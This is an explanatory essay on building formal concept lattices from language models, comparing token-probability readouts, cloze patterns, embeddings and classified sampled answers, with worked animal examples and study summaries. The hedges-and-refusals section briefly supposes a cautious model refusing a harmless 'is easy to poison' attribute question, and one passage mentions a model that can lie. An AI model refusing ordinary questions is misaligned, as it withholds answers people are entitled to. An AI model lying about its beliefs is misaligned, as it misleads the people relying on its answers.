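# Token probabilities and sampled answers: two ways to extract a language model's categories

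## Object-attribute tables and the two ways to fill a cell

Formal concept analysis is a branch of mathematics that derives categories from a table of objects and their attributes. Rudolf Wille introduced it in the early 1980s. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (Ignatov, 2017) lists software engineering, knowledge discovery and ontology construction among the field's uses. The standard textbook is Ganter and Wille's *Formal Concept Analysis* (second edition, 2024).

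The mathematics is the same wherever the table comes from. A zoologist can fill it in from a field guide, and a researcher can fill it in by asking a language model about one cell at a time (does an eagle have wings? does a trout fly?). When the model supplies the answers, the resulting categories belong, in some sense, to the model. That sense depends on whether the researcher fills each cell with the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" before it writes anything, or with the answer it then writes.

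### From a table to concepts and rules

The following table of four animals and four attributes is invented.

| | has wings | flies | lays eggs | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | × | × | × | |
| penguin | × | | × | × |
| bat | × | × | | |
| trout | | | × | × |

Such a grid is an object-attribute table, technically called a formal context. It consists of a set G of objects, a set M of attributes and a relation I, which contains the pair (g, m) whenever object g has attribute m. A cross marks each pair in I.

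If A is a set of objects, A′ is the set of attributes that every object in A has. If B is a set of attributes, B′ is the set of objects that have every attribute in B. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. In words, B contains exactly the attributes that all the objects in A share, and no object outside A has all of those attributes. A is called the concept's extent and B its intent.

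To find a formal concept starting from the bat, we list its attributes, wings and flying, and then find every animal that has both. These are the bat and the eagle. They share no other attributes, so the process stops at the formal concept ({eagle, bat}, {has wings, flies}). The bat alone is not a concept in this table, because the eagle has every attribute the bat has.

The same procedure works starting from an attribute. Only the penguin and the trout swim, and both also lay eggs, so starting from swimming gives the concept ({penguin, trout}, {lays eggs, swims}). The bat and the trout have no attributes in common. Every animal satisfies an empty list of attributes, so starting from these two gives the most general concept, which contains all four animals and no attributes.

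Ignatov gives a general method for finding formal concepts. For any set of objects X, we compute X′, the set of attributes they all share, and then find all the objects that have every attribute in X′. These objects and X′ always form a formal concept, and every formal concept can be found this way. The four animals form 16 subsets, but several give the same concept, so there are only nine concepts.

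| Objects | Attributes they share |
|---|---|
| eagle, penguin, bat, trout | (none) |
| eagle, penguin, bat | has wings |
| eagle, penguin, trout | lays eggs |
| eagle, bat | has wings, flies |
| eagle, penguin | has wings, lays eggs |
| penguin, trout | lays eggs, swims |
| eagle | has wings, flies, lays eggs |
| penguin | has wings, lays eggs, swims |
| (none) | all four |

In the worst case, the number of concepts is 2 to the power of the number of objects or attributes, whichever is smaller. A 20-by-20 table can therefore have more than a million concepts, so practical software avoids going through all the subsets.

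The nine concepts can be ordered using the definition in *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025), which places one concept below another when its objects are a subset of the other's objects and its attributes include all of the other's attributes. The eagle's concept lies below both the eagle-and-bat concept and the eagle-and-penguin concept, so the order is not a tree in which everything has a single parent. All the formal concepts of a table, ordered this way from general to specific, make up its concept lattice. Any two concepts in a lattice have a most specific concept above both and a most general one below both.

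The table doesn't name these concepts. Most readers would call the eagle and the penguin "birds", but that word isn't in the table. Xiong and Staab count this as an advantage when the table comes from a language model. Birds that both swim and hunt have no common name in English, but they can still form a formal concept. A study that only checks a model against a dictionary of human categories would miss it.

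The table also yields implications, which are rules of the form "whatever has A also has B" that hold for every object in the table. "Flies implies wings" holds, since the eagle and the bat are the only fliers and both have wings. "Wings implies flies" fails only because of the penguin, so a single wrong cross marking the penguin as a flier would make this false rule hold. "Swims implies lays eggs" also holds, and every other implication of the table follows from it and "flies implies wings".

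That last rule is false for animals in general, and dolphins are a counterexample. An implication is only guaranteed to hold for the objects in the table. Ignatov gives a similar example, a table of five students in which a student's mark determines the student's gender, and he attributes this to coincidence in a very small dataset. So when a rule extracted from a language model looks odd, the cause may be the model or the choice of objects.

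### What a language model puts out

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Together, these probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024) illustrate this in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw may give "David", and the second, with "David" now part of the input, may give "Fincher".

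Programs usually work with the logarithm of a token's probability, called the logprob. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and a logprob of −1.31 means a probability of about 0.27. Programs use logprobs because the probability of a long text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, can be too small for a computer to store. In Keeling and Street's example, a sequence of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.000014, and the logarithm of that is about −11.2. Anyone with the logprob can recover the probability.

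Before there are probabilities there are raw scores, called logits, one for each token. The model's last step turns the logits x into probabilities p, and a setting called temperature, T, enters at this point:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

As an invented example, suppose a model is asked whether eagles swim, it can answer only "yes" or "no", and the logit for "no" is higher by 1. At temperature 1, "yes" has a probability of 0.27. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 0.12, and raising it to 2 increases it to 0.38. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, has the same effect, and most interfaces treat a temperature of 0 as a request for it. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "no" every time, whether "yes" has a probability of 0.27 or 0.01.

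### Two readouts

A readout is the procedure that turns a model's output into the value of a cell. In the probability readout, the researcher ends the prompt where the answer should begin and, before the model writes anything, looks up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two gives the yes-probability, a number between 0 and 1. Classical formal concept analysis needs crosses and blanks, so the researcher then applies a threshold to decide which cells are filled. Xiong and Staab built their lattices in a related way. They used masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and sentence patterns such as "… is an animal that can …". They took the probability of the object or attribute word itself instead of the probability of "yes", pooled the results over several patterns and applied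 a threshold.

The other readout lets the model answer and then classifies the text as yes, no or neither. With one greedy answer per question, the cell is either filled or empty. With many answers sampled at a higher temperature, the cell holds the yes-frequency, the share of answers classified as "yes", which is again a number between 0 and 1. Cognitive scientists have used the one-answer version on a large scale, in place of people checking every pairing of an object and an attribute. For *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), researchers had GPT-3 list features for 30 items, 580 in all, and then asked about every pairing with prompts like "In one word, Yes/No: Are alligators ectothermic?" at temperature 0. This raised the number of filled cells from 786 to 7,845, out of 17,400. Much of that growth is to be expected, because lists leave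 out obvious features, but the count doesn't show how many of the newly filled cells are mistakes. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023) reports asking a single model 597,670 such questions. In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025), researchers asked Flan-T5 XXL about every empty cell of an existing table and used GPT-4o to re-verify its answers. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o fill in yes-or-no attributes for animals, plants, foods and more abstract things, and used the resulting table as ground truth for testing the internal representations of other models.

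### What a number in a cell stands for

Suppose a cell holds 0.8. The most cautious reading is that 0.8 is a propensity, meaning how strongly the model tends to answer "yes" to this question in this wording. This reading describes only the model's output, so it doesn't require a theory of whether language models have beliefs. If "Do penguins swim?" and "Is it true that penguins swim?" yield different numbers, the numbers describe two different propensities and don't conflict.

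But researchers often want the number to be a credence, a degree of confidence that a statement is true. Keeling and Street doubt that a credence can be read directly from the model's probabilities. Those probabilities belong to tokens and a credence belongs to a proposition, so some principle has to connect them, and the obvious candidates have problems. The yes-probability reasonably leaves out irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", but it also leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which are relevant. If a model puts 70% on "yes" and 12% on "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of confidence. Rewording is also a problem, because two phrasings of the same proposition should not produce two credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive.

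Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, take the opposite side. They define a model's credence in a proposition p as the probability that it assents when asked "Is it the case that p?", divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. They would deliberately exclude phrases like "I am quite sure", because these are the model's comments on its own confidence, and we can check whether the comments match the credence only if we measure the credence separately. This is a fair answer to the difficulty about "probably", but a weaker answer to the problem of rewording, which the definition settles by choosing one form of the question. Hofweber and colleagues also say that their definition covers only beliefs that show in answers, so it fails for a model that can lie. They add that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs to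 measure, because its internal states serve to match the text, whether or not the text is true.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single hidden degree of belief explains what models do. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 16 differently framed requests about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The cases, 500 in each of three domains, came from screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put held-out responses in the right order in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons; for weaker models, they did much worse. So the word "credence" is useful for a strong model, at least when the question is about an uncertain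 event. The study did not test questions about attributes, such as whether bats lay eggs. Smolin and Wilder also infer the credence from many responses and do not identify it with any one of them, so on this view a cell based on one question holds a noisy measurement.

The 0.8 might instead measure the degree to which an attribute applies, rather than uncertainty. If the table had a row for "bird", an ornithologist who knows every species would still hesitate between a cross and a blank in the "flies" column, because some birds fly and others do not. For an obscure island bird that either flies or doesn't, a value of 0.8 could only reflect incomplete knowledge, and more knowledge would push it to 0 or 1. The four-animal table also contains a case of degree, since only female eagles lay eggs.

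Belohlavek and Vychodil (2014), in *Attribute Dependencies for Data with Grades*, work out concepts of this kind for rules. In their tables, an object can be red to degree 0.7, and "unhealthy food to at least 0.5 and little activity to at least 0.9" can imply "high cholesterol to at least 0.7". They treat the grades as degrees of truth, which combine by fixed formulas. If something is brown to degree 0.8 and heavy to degree 0.5, then under one common formula, multiplication, it is brown and heavy to degree 0.4. No fixed formula combines credences in this way. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that an animal has wings and 0.5 that it flies may have any credence from 0.3 to 0.5 that it does both, depending on how closely the two go together. The same is true of the proportions of a species that have each attribute. Anyone who applies methods for graded tables to yes-probabilities therefore assumes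 that the probability of writing "yes" is a degree of truth, which is not obvious.

When a cell is hard to fill because the attribute is a matter of degree, better columns can solve the problem. Ignatov describes conceptual scaling, which replaces a many-valued attribute with several yes-or-no attributes. "Flies" could become "some members fly", "most members fly" and "all members fly". The row for "bird" then gets crosses in the first two columns and a blank in the third. The new columns also add a few rules, such as "all members fly implies most members fly", that hold because of how the columns are built. Each new question has a definite answer, so if a model's yes-probability for one of them is still 0.8, we must read that number as a propensity or a credence.

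## Filling a cell from token probabilities

### From a question to a number

The researcher first turns the cell into a question, such as "Can a penguin fly? Answer yes or no." Some researchers also write the start of the reply. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tried prompts with and without the opening "My answer is", which leaves the model only one word to supply.

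The prompt can also explain what the attribute means. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, had four versions of the open model Qwen2.5 judge whether each of 100 statements expresses a causal relationship, and compared the probabilities of answer words such as "True" and "False". The smallest version, with 3 billion parameters, was right 45% of the time without a definition of causality and 68% with a detailed one. An instruction-tuned version with 14 billion parameters scored 77 to 78% with or without the definition. That is still a modest score, because 63 of the statements were not causal, so answering "false" every time would have scored 63%. In the animal table, a short definition could settle whether an animal that can paddle to safety counts as one that swims.

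The program then runs the model only once. Katz contrasts this with letting the model reason briefly before answering, which might take 50 to 100 tokens, each requiring its own pass.

Several tokens can stand for the same answer, because a vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "Yes" and "yes", and often for the same words with a space in front. The researcher lists these variants in advance and adds up their probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) describes the same step for colour words, where the total for "red" includes "Red" and both forms with a leading space. The probabilities can be added because the next token can be at most one of the variants. If the program returns logprobs, the researcher has to convert them to probabilities first, because adding logprobs multiplies the probabilities.

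The yes-probability is then

P(yes variants) / [P(yes variants) + P(no variants)]

At a threshold of 0.5, the cell gets a cross exactly when the "yes" variants together outweigh the "no" variants.

### The penguin's cell

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the first token of its reply to "Can a penguin fly?" The numbers are invented.

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.28 |
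| yes | 0.02 |
| No | 0.25 |
| no | 0.20 |
| any other opening | 0.25 |

Comparing only the capitalised forms gives 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.25), or 0.53, so the researcher puts a cross in the cell. Adding all the variants gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 0.40, so the cell stays empty, which prevents the false rule "wings implies flies".

Counting only the capitalised forms is misleading here because the model splits its probability for "no" almost evenly between two spellings but puts nearly all of its probability for "yes" on the capitalised one. If it split both words in the same proportion, leaving out the lower-case forms would not affect the comparison. The table is supposed to describe the model, so the full sum is the better measurement whether or not it gives the zoologically correct answer. A model that really leaned toward "yes" should get a cross.

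Normalising discards the 0.25 that went to other openings, some of which may lead to a "yes" or a "no" later in the sentence. Katz compares this to a forced-choice experiment, in which the participant has to pick one of the listed answers. The total probability of the listed answers is therefore worth recording. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), models sorted patients into "high" and "low" risk, and variants of those two words together held at least 98% of the probability in every pass. Normalising can then change a value by at most 0.02, whereas in the penguin's cell it raises the value from 0.30 to 0.40.

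The study of colour words also found that instruction-tuned models put almost all their probability on the expected answers. Neither study covered the attributes of animals, but their results suggest that a probability of 0.25 on other openings is unusually high for a model told to answer with one of two words. A researcher who sees such a figure probably needs to revise the prompt.

Katz points out that normalising never changes which answer is ahead, so a researcher who only wants to know whether "yes" beats "no" can skip it. Normalising matters if the threshold isn't 0.5 or if the cell keeps its graded value. The clinical study also reports the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two totals, which for the penguin is ln(0.30 / 0.45), or about −0.41. Log-odds are useful near the ends of the scale, where yes-probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same but have log-odds of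 4.6 and 6.9.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" both thresholded and graded. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether most people would agree. They treated a model as a single survey respondent by taking its more probable answer, and as a simulated population by reading a 0.9 probability of "yes" as nine people in ten agreeing. A value in a cell could therefore also mean the share of people who would say yes, though the evidence for that reading is moderate. Scores for how widely shared each statement was, computed from the simulated populations, correlated with the scores from people at 0.43 at best, while the reliability of the human scores themselves was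 0.60.

### Hiding a word instead of asking a question

Xiong and Staab fill the table without asking the model anything. Their sentence patterns are cloze tests, in which a word is missing. For animals they wrote three:

- "The … is an animal that can …"
- "The … is a type of animal that has the ability to …"
- "An animal known as the … has the ability to …"

One gap holds the object and the other holds the attribute. The researcher fills in one of them and has the model predict the other, which must be a single token. In Xiong and Staab's animal table, the animals have single-token names but a behaviour can take several tokens ("live on land"), so the model predicts the animal. One sentence about flying gives the probabilities of all 354 animals, so three patterns and 25 behaviours require 75 sentences. Asking a yes-or-no question about every cell would take 8,850 questions.

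Each cell now has three probabilities, one per pattern. Xiong and Staab combine them by taking either the average or the maximum. An awkward pattern lowers the average, but the maximum can still be high if the pair sounds natural in just one pattern.

The combined probabilities are usually far too small for a threshold such as 0.5, because all the animals compete for the same gap. In the correct version of this table about 40% of the cells are filled, so an average behaviour belongs to roughly 143 animals. Even if the model gave no probability to any other word, these animals would get less than 0.007 each on average. Xiong and Staab therefore take logarithms and rescale them so that the lowest value in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

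value = (log p − log p_min) / (log p_max − log p_min)

Suppose the highest probability in the four-animal table is 0.1, the lowest is 0.00001, and the probability for the penguin's flying cell is 0.001. On a logarithmic scale, 0.001 is halfway between the highest and lowest, so the cell's value is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.6, the cell stays empty.

This rescaling makes every cell depend on the rest of the table. If the researcher adds an animal with a rare name and the lowest probability falls to 0.0000001, the penguin's value rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Its cell now gets a cross, although the model's output for the penguin has not changed. A yes-probability doesn't have this problem, because it comes from one question about one cell.

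In Xiong and Staab's tests, a threshold of about 0.6 worked best, and raising it further did little harm. They also tried passing each cell separately through a sigmoid function. The best threshold was then about 0.5, and the results were more sensitive to higher thresholds. They found these values by comparing their results with correct tables. A researcher exploring a new domain has no such table and must choose the threshold another way.

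### How well the cloze method worked

Xiong and Staab tested the method on three tables. They took regions and their official languages from the database Wikidata, compiled the behaviours of animals by hand, and took diseases and their symptoms from a public dataset. They used versions of BERT, an early masked language model, and related models trained on biomedical text. As a baseline, they predicted each pairing from the distance between the model's embeddings of the object and the attribute, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.

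One test ranked the candidates for each pairing by probability and measured how high the correct one came. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position, so first place gives 1 and fourth place gives 0.25. For official languages, the standard-size BERT scored 0.842 with maximum pooling, and the baseline scored 0.340. The correct answer came first 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the baseline. For animal behaviours, the three general versions of BERT scored only about 0.2, and the baseline scored 0.1 or less.

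Xiong and Staab suggest that regions and languages appeared together more often in BERT's training text because it included Wikipedia. The results for diseases support this explanation, since the biomedical models did much better than general BERT, and results were better for common diseases than for rare ones.

The number of correct answers per item may also explain part of the gap. A region in the first table has 1.2 official languages on average, while an animal in the second has ten behaviours, only one of which can come first. If the ranking covers all 25 behaviours, without removing the other correct ones, a perfect ranking would score about 0.29 and a random one about 0.15. On that assumption, 0.2 is still weak, but it is closer to the best possible score than it looks.

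In a separate test, the method predicted which concepts each object belongs to. The table below gives the results for maximum pooling, with the baseline in brackets. The F1 score combines the share of predicted memberships that are correct with the share of true memberships that the method finds. Mean average precision measures how well the method ranks correct concepts above incorrect ones.

| Table | Size | Cells filled | Model | F1 | Mean average precision |
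|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official languages | 165 × 45 | 2.59% | BERT-base | 0.703 (0.214) | 0.667 (0.027) |
| Animal behaviours | 354 × 25 | 40.3% | BERT-base | 0.620 (0.269) | 0.413 (0.393) |
| Disease symptoms | 122 × 33 | 6.76% | BioBERT | 0.611 (0.345) | 0.389 (0.256) |

For official languages, the cloze method is clearly better than the baseline on both F1 and the ranking measure. For animals, it more than doubles the F1 score but barely improves the ranking. Only F1 depends on where the threshold lies, so the F1 gain for animals probably comes mostly from a better-placed threshold. The cloze probabilities for animals seem to separate true from false pairings only slightly better than the baseline does.

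A fairly high F1 score is also easy to get on a table this full. Putting a cross in every cell would score about 0.57, counting cell by cell. Xiong and Staab score concepts, so the comparison is rough, but 0.62 is not much higher. With BioBERT, one of the biomedical models, the baseline did as well on animals as the cloze method. The animal table is the one most like the four-animal example, and these results give little reason to trust a lattice of animals built this way from BERT.

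### Expected words and true statements

A cloze probability measures how expected a word is in a sentence, not whether the completed sentence is true. Penguins can breathe, but few people would write "The penguin is an animal that can breathe", so a model may give "breathe" a low probability. It might give "fly" a higher one, because texts about penguins often mention flight, even if only to say that penguins can't fly.

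Xiong and Staab give a theoretical argument that text should still reveal the table. They assume that there is a true object-attribute table and that every sentence is made by drawing a true pairing at random and inserting it into a pattern. A simple algorithm can then count how often each object and attribute occur in the same sentence, and its normalised counts reveal the table as the number of sentences grows.

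The argument assumes that nobody in the imagined world writes "Penguins cannot fly" and that obvious facts appear as readily as surprising ones. Applied to real text, the same algorithm would count "Penguins cannot fly" as evidence that penguins fly. BERT can do better because it takes the surrounding words into account, but it still learns from what people choose to write. Xiong and Staab acknowledge that real text is noisier than their model of it and consider an exact reconstruction improbable. They also prove that irrelevant information in a pattern can distort the measured link between object and attribute. The distortion has an upper limit that depends on how much uncertainty about other factors the pattern leaves. They therefore emphasize choosing good patterns.

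Word frequency causes a related problem. When the model predicts a missing animal, a common name such as "dog" has an advantage over "okapi" in every column. A yes-probability avoids this because it compares the same two words in every cell. It may still include a general bias toward "yes", but that bias doesn't depend on how common the animal's name is.

The cloze method also suits masked models better than the left-to-right models behind today's chatbots. A left-to-right model predicts a word only from the text before it, so the gap has to come at the end, as in "The official language of Austria is …", rather than at the start, as in "… serves as the official language in Austria". Xiong and Staab say that researchers could adapt their method to left-to-right models, although patterns with the gap at the end may not fit every domain. The restriction to single tokens is another obstacle.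 In the animal table, the gap in "The penguin is an animal that can …" has to be filled with a behaviour, which may take several tokens.

### Whether a yes-probability is a direct measurement

Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences can avoid both restrictions. Linguists have used this method for years to test models on grammar. If a model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", it has presumably learned something about subject-verb agreement. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) examines whether asking the model about the same material leads to the same conclusion.

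They tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. There were four tasks, each with a direct measurement and three differently worded prompts:

- **Predicting a word.** The direct method took the probability of a sentence's actual last word. The prompts asked which word was most likely to come next, and Hu and Levy took the probability of the same word as the answer. The material was 384 simple factual sentences and 222 openings of news articles.
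- **Comparing two words.** In 395 pairs of sentences, one ending was plausible and the other was not, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
- **Judging one sentence.** The prompts asked whether a sentence was good English, and Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The direct method compared the probabilities of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical counterpart, in 735 such pairs.
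- **Comparing two sentences.** The pairs were the same, but the prompts showed both sentences and asked for the number of the better one.

The direct method nearly always did best. Exceptions included a preliminary test in Mandarin, where GPT-3.5 chose the better of two sentences 80% of the time when prompted and 60% by direct measurement. The correlation between direct and prompted results tended to weaken as the task and the wording moved further from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

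Hu and Levy did not compare yes-probabilities with sampled answers, so their paper does not show that a yes-probability is better than a sampled "yes", though its title could suggest this. Their prompted results were themselves token probabilities, and in the task about single sentences they compared "Yes" with "No" after a question, as the yes-probability does. A yes-probability is therefore a prompted measurement in their terms, not a direct one. The direct measurement for the penguin's cell would compare the probability of "Penguins can fly" with that of "Penguins cannot fly". This comparison would again be affected by the difference between what people tend to write and what is true.

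The single-sentence task also favoured the direct method. The direct method compared the two sentences of a pair, while the prompted model had to judge each sentence correctly on its own. When the prompts showed both sentences, accuracy rose for every model that had scored above chance.

### Later tests on newer models

The models Hu and Levy tested are now old and mostly small. Pasternak reports that Hu and Frank (2024) found that the gap between prompting and direct measurement shrank as models became larger and more capable. Hu and Frank attributed the gap to the extra demands of answering a question about a sentence, which smaller models handle poorly.

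In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) studied 21 open models and found that both methods were highly accurate. They also tested whether a model's prompted answers reflect its own sentence probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. They found no evidence of this, so high accuracy on both measures doesn't prove that the answers draw on the sentence probabilities.

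Pasternak's more recent test concerns emphasis and covers 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to a friend, and nothing to anyone else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind, including some in which emphasis affects only how natural a sentence sounds, and marked emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

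Pasternak tested yes-or-no questions under fairer conditions than Hu and Levy did. Pasternak counted a pair as correct if the model leaned more toward "Yes" for the good sentence than for the bad one. This scoring needed no threshold and cancelled out any constant bias toward "Yes". Yes-or-no questions still gave the weakest results overall, and their accuracy fell to roughly chance level when Pasternak replaced the usual marks of emphasis with random strings of symbols.

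Sentence probabilities beat chance in all 17 models, but in some of the larger models a forced choice between the two sentences was more accurate, reaching 95.3% with the largest Gemma 4 model. Pasternak attributes this to how seldom models produce emphasis unprompted, which gives sentences that contain it low probabilities for reasons unrelated to their meaning. A forced choice avoids this problem because the emphasis is already in the prompt, and it also shows the model how the two sentences differ. In the experiment with random symbols, sentence probabilities generally lost more accuracy than forced choices did, which supports this explanation.

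This matters for object-attribute tables because many of the statements to be tested, such as "Trout have wings", are rarely written. Pasternak suggests testing plainly false statements in future work for the same reason. If the explanation carries over, sentence probabilities would be a poor way to fill such cells, and asking a capable model would be better. Given these results, a researcher could also show the model "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" together, ask which is true, and repeat the question with the order reversed. None of these studies tried this on a table of attributes, and Pasternak notes that better prompts might have improved the yes-or-no results.

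The choice of method depends on more than accuracy, because the methods may measure different abilities. Pasternak loosely compares sentence probabilities to production and prompted judgments to comprehension, and sees no reason to treat either as the model's one true competence. By the same reasoning, a lattice built from yes-probabilities describes how a model judges statements it is given, while one built from cloze probabilities describes what it tends to write.

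### Reading the table from embeddings

Xiong fills cells using the model's internal embeddings instead of its answers or token probabilities. He represents each object by averaging the model's last-layer activations over the tokens of the object's name and then over its synonyms. For each attribute, he takes objects already labelled as having or lacking it and finds the direction in the embedding space that best separates the two groups. The threshold lies midway between the groups' average positions along that direction, and an object beyond it gets a cross. A sigmoid function can turn the distance from the threshold into a graded value. On animals, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached F1 scores of 82 to 83%, compared with about 45% for random directions. On events, which are more abstract, they reached 70 to 72%. These scores measure agreement with labels that GPT-4o supplied.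 The method needs some of those labels before it can fill any cells, and it also needs access to the model's internals. A cross means that the embedding contains enough information to predict the label, but the same model might still answer "no" when asked whether the object has the attribute.

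## Filling a cell from sampled answers

### From a question to a classified answer

The other way to fill the penguin's cell is to let the model write a reply and then classify that reply. This works with any model that returns text, and it lets the model reason before it answers, but it adds the step of deciding what each reply means.

People can do this by hand if there are few replies. For *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave 25 models 72 items in each language and mapped the 1,800 free-text replies per language to "true" or "false" themselves. A table with thousands of columns needs a program. For *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, the program cut each reply off after five tokens and searched it, ignoring case, for "True" or "Yes" and for "False" or "No". In the rare cases where it found none, it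 recorded "False".

A rule like this works for one-word replies but can misclassify longer ones. "That is not true" contains "true", and "I don't know" contains "no" if the program matches strings of letters instead of whole words. The five-token limit also cuts off a reply that begins "Penguins are birds, but they", so a reply that was going to end in "yes" would count as a "no". If the model reasons first, the program should read only the final answer, and the prompt can include an instruction to put that answer on a separate line.

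### One greedy answer or many samples

In the invented penguin example, capitalized "Yes" had a probability of 0.28, more than any other single token, although the two spellings of "no" had 0.45 together. Greedy decoding therefore answers "Yes", the penguin gets a cross, and the false rule "wings implies flies" enters the table. The answer also doesn't show how close the decision was.

Of 20 replies drawn at temperature 1, on average six would begin with "yes", nine with "no" and five in some other way. The researcher can take the majority answer, which again gives a cross or a blank, or keep the frequency of "yes" as a graded value and apply a threshold later. With 20 replies, this frequency is only a rough estimate, and it also depends on the temperature.

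Most evaluations of language models nevertheless use one output per question, as *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) points out. That study found that greedy decoding and sampling gave consistent scores on benchmarks with a narrow range of answers, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU, and that scores varied most in mathematics and programming. Yes-or-no questions also have a narrow range of answers, so the overall accuracy of a table probably doesn't depend much on whether its answers are sampled or decoded greedily. But a lattice depends on individual cells, so two runs that make the same number of mistakes in different cells can produce different concepts.

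In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each judge text it had written earlier. They reran 200 of these tests five times each with the same prompts and settings, and on average 92.3% of a test's runs agreed with its most common result. A test with mixed results has one or two dissenting runs out of five, so between 19% and 39% of the tests must have had mixed results. These tests were harder than asking whether penguins fly, but they suggest that single answers from recent models are less stable than the 92.3% average makes them seem.

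Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all of this variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the deliberate randomness of sampling, which greedy decoding turns off, from randomness that remains without it. A researcher who uses greedy answers should therefore still ask some of the questions twice.

### Hedges and refusals

Suppose a model answers "Do bats swim?" 20 times. Eight replies mean yes, six mean no, and six hedge with answers such as "Only if they fall into water." The cell's value depends on how the researcher treats the hedges.

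| Treatment of hedges | Value | Cell at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| count them as "no" | 8/20 = 0.40 | blank |
| leave them out | 8/14 = 0.57 | cross |
| leave the cell open | none | undecided |

In the animal table, the rule "swims implies lays eggs" holds if the bat's cell for "swims" is blank. A cross there breaks the rule, because the bat would then swim but not lay eggs. If the cell stays open, the rule is undecided. The rule "flies implies wings" holds in all three cases.

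Counting hedges as "no" treats hesitation as denial, while leaving them out can overstate agreement. For example, if 18 of 20 replies hedge and the other two say yes, leaving out the hedges gives the cell a value of 1. Researchers should record the share of hedges in either case, since a high share suggests that the attribute is a matter of degree and needs a column that can capture this.

A refusal usually has more to do with the question than with the animal. If the table had a column "is easy to poison", a cautious model might refuse to answer for all four animals. If refusals counted as "no", none of the animals would be marked as easy to poison, and the rule "easy to poison implies flies" would hold only because no animal in the table could contradict it. Leaving the cells open avoids this.

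Formal concept analysis has methods for open cells. In attribute exploration, a program generates candidate rules and an expert judges whether each one holds. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) describes a version in which the expert may answer "unknown". The program then adds a fictitious counterexample to block the rule from being accepted, and stores it separately from the real ones. At the end, the researcher has the rules known to hold, the real counterexamples and a record of what remains unsettled. *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) applies attribute exploration to a table of rare diseases.

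### Listing features and checking them

So far the columns have been fixed in advance. A researcher without predefined columns can ask the model to list each object's features, but the lists alone make a poor table, because leaving out a feature is different from denying it. In the study of 786 concepts, most people listed "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but few other things. When asked directly, most agreed that ducks, beer bottles and cellos also have long necks.

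The instructions often shorten the lists further. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) prompts a model for exactly four associations, situations or properties that come to mind "as spontaneously as possible". A table built from such lists would have at most four crosses in each row.

The number of people who list a feature is a poor standard for judging a yes-frequency. If only three people in 30 list "cool" for a cucumber, the other 27 wouldn't necessarily deny that a cucumber is cool. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses human data in which 30 people listed features for each concept, and compares the count for one feature with the count for an alternative. Most of the resulting scores are close to 0 or 1, because if one of the two features appears on a concept's lists, the other usually doesn't. The scores computed from language models' sentence probabilities are spread much more evenly.

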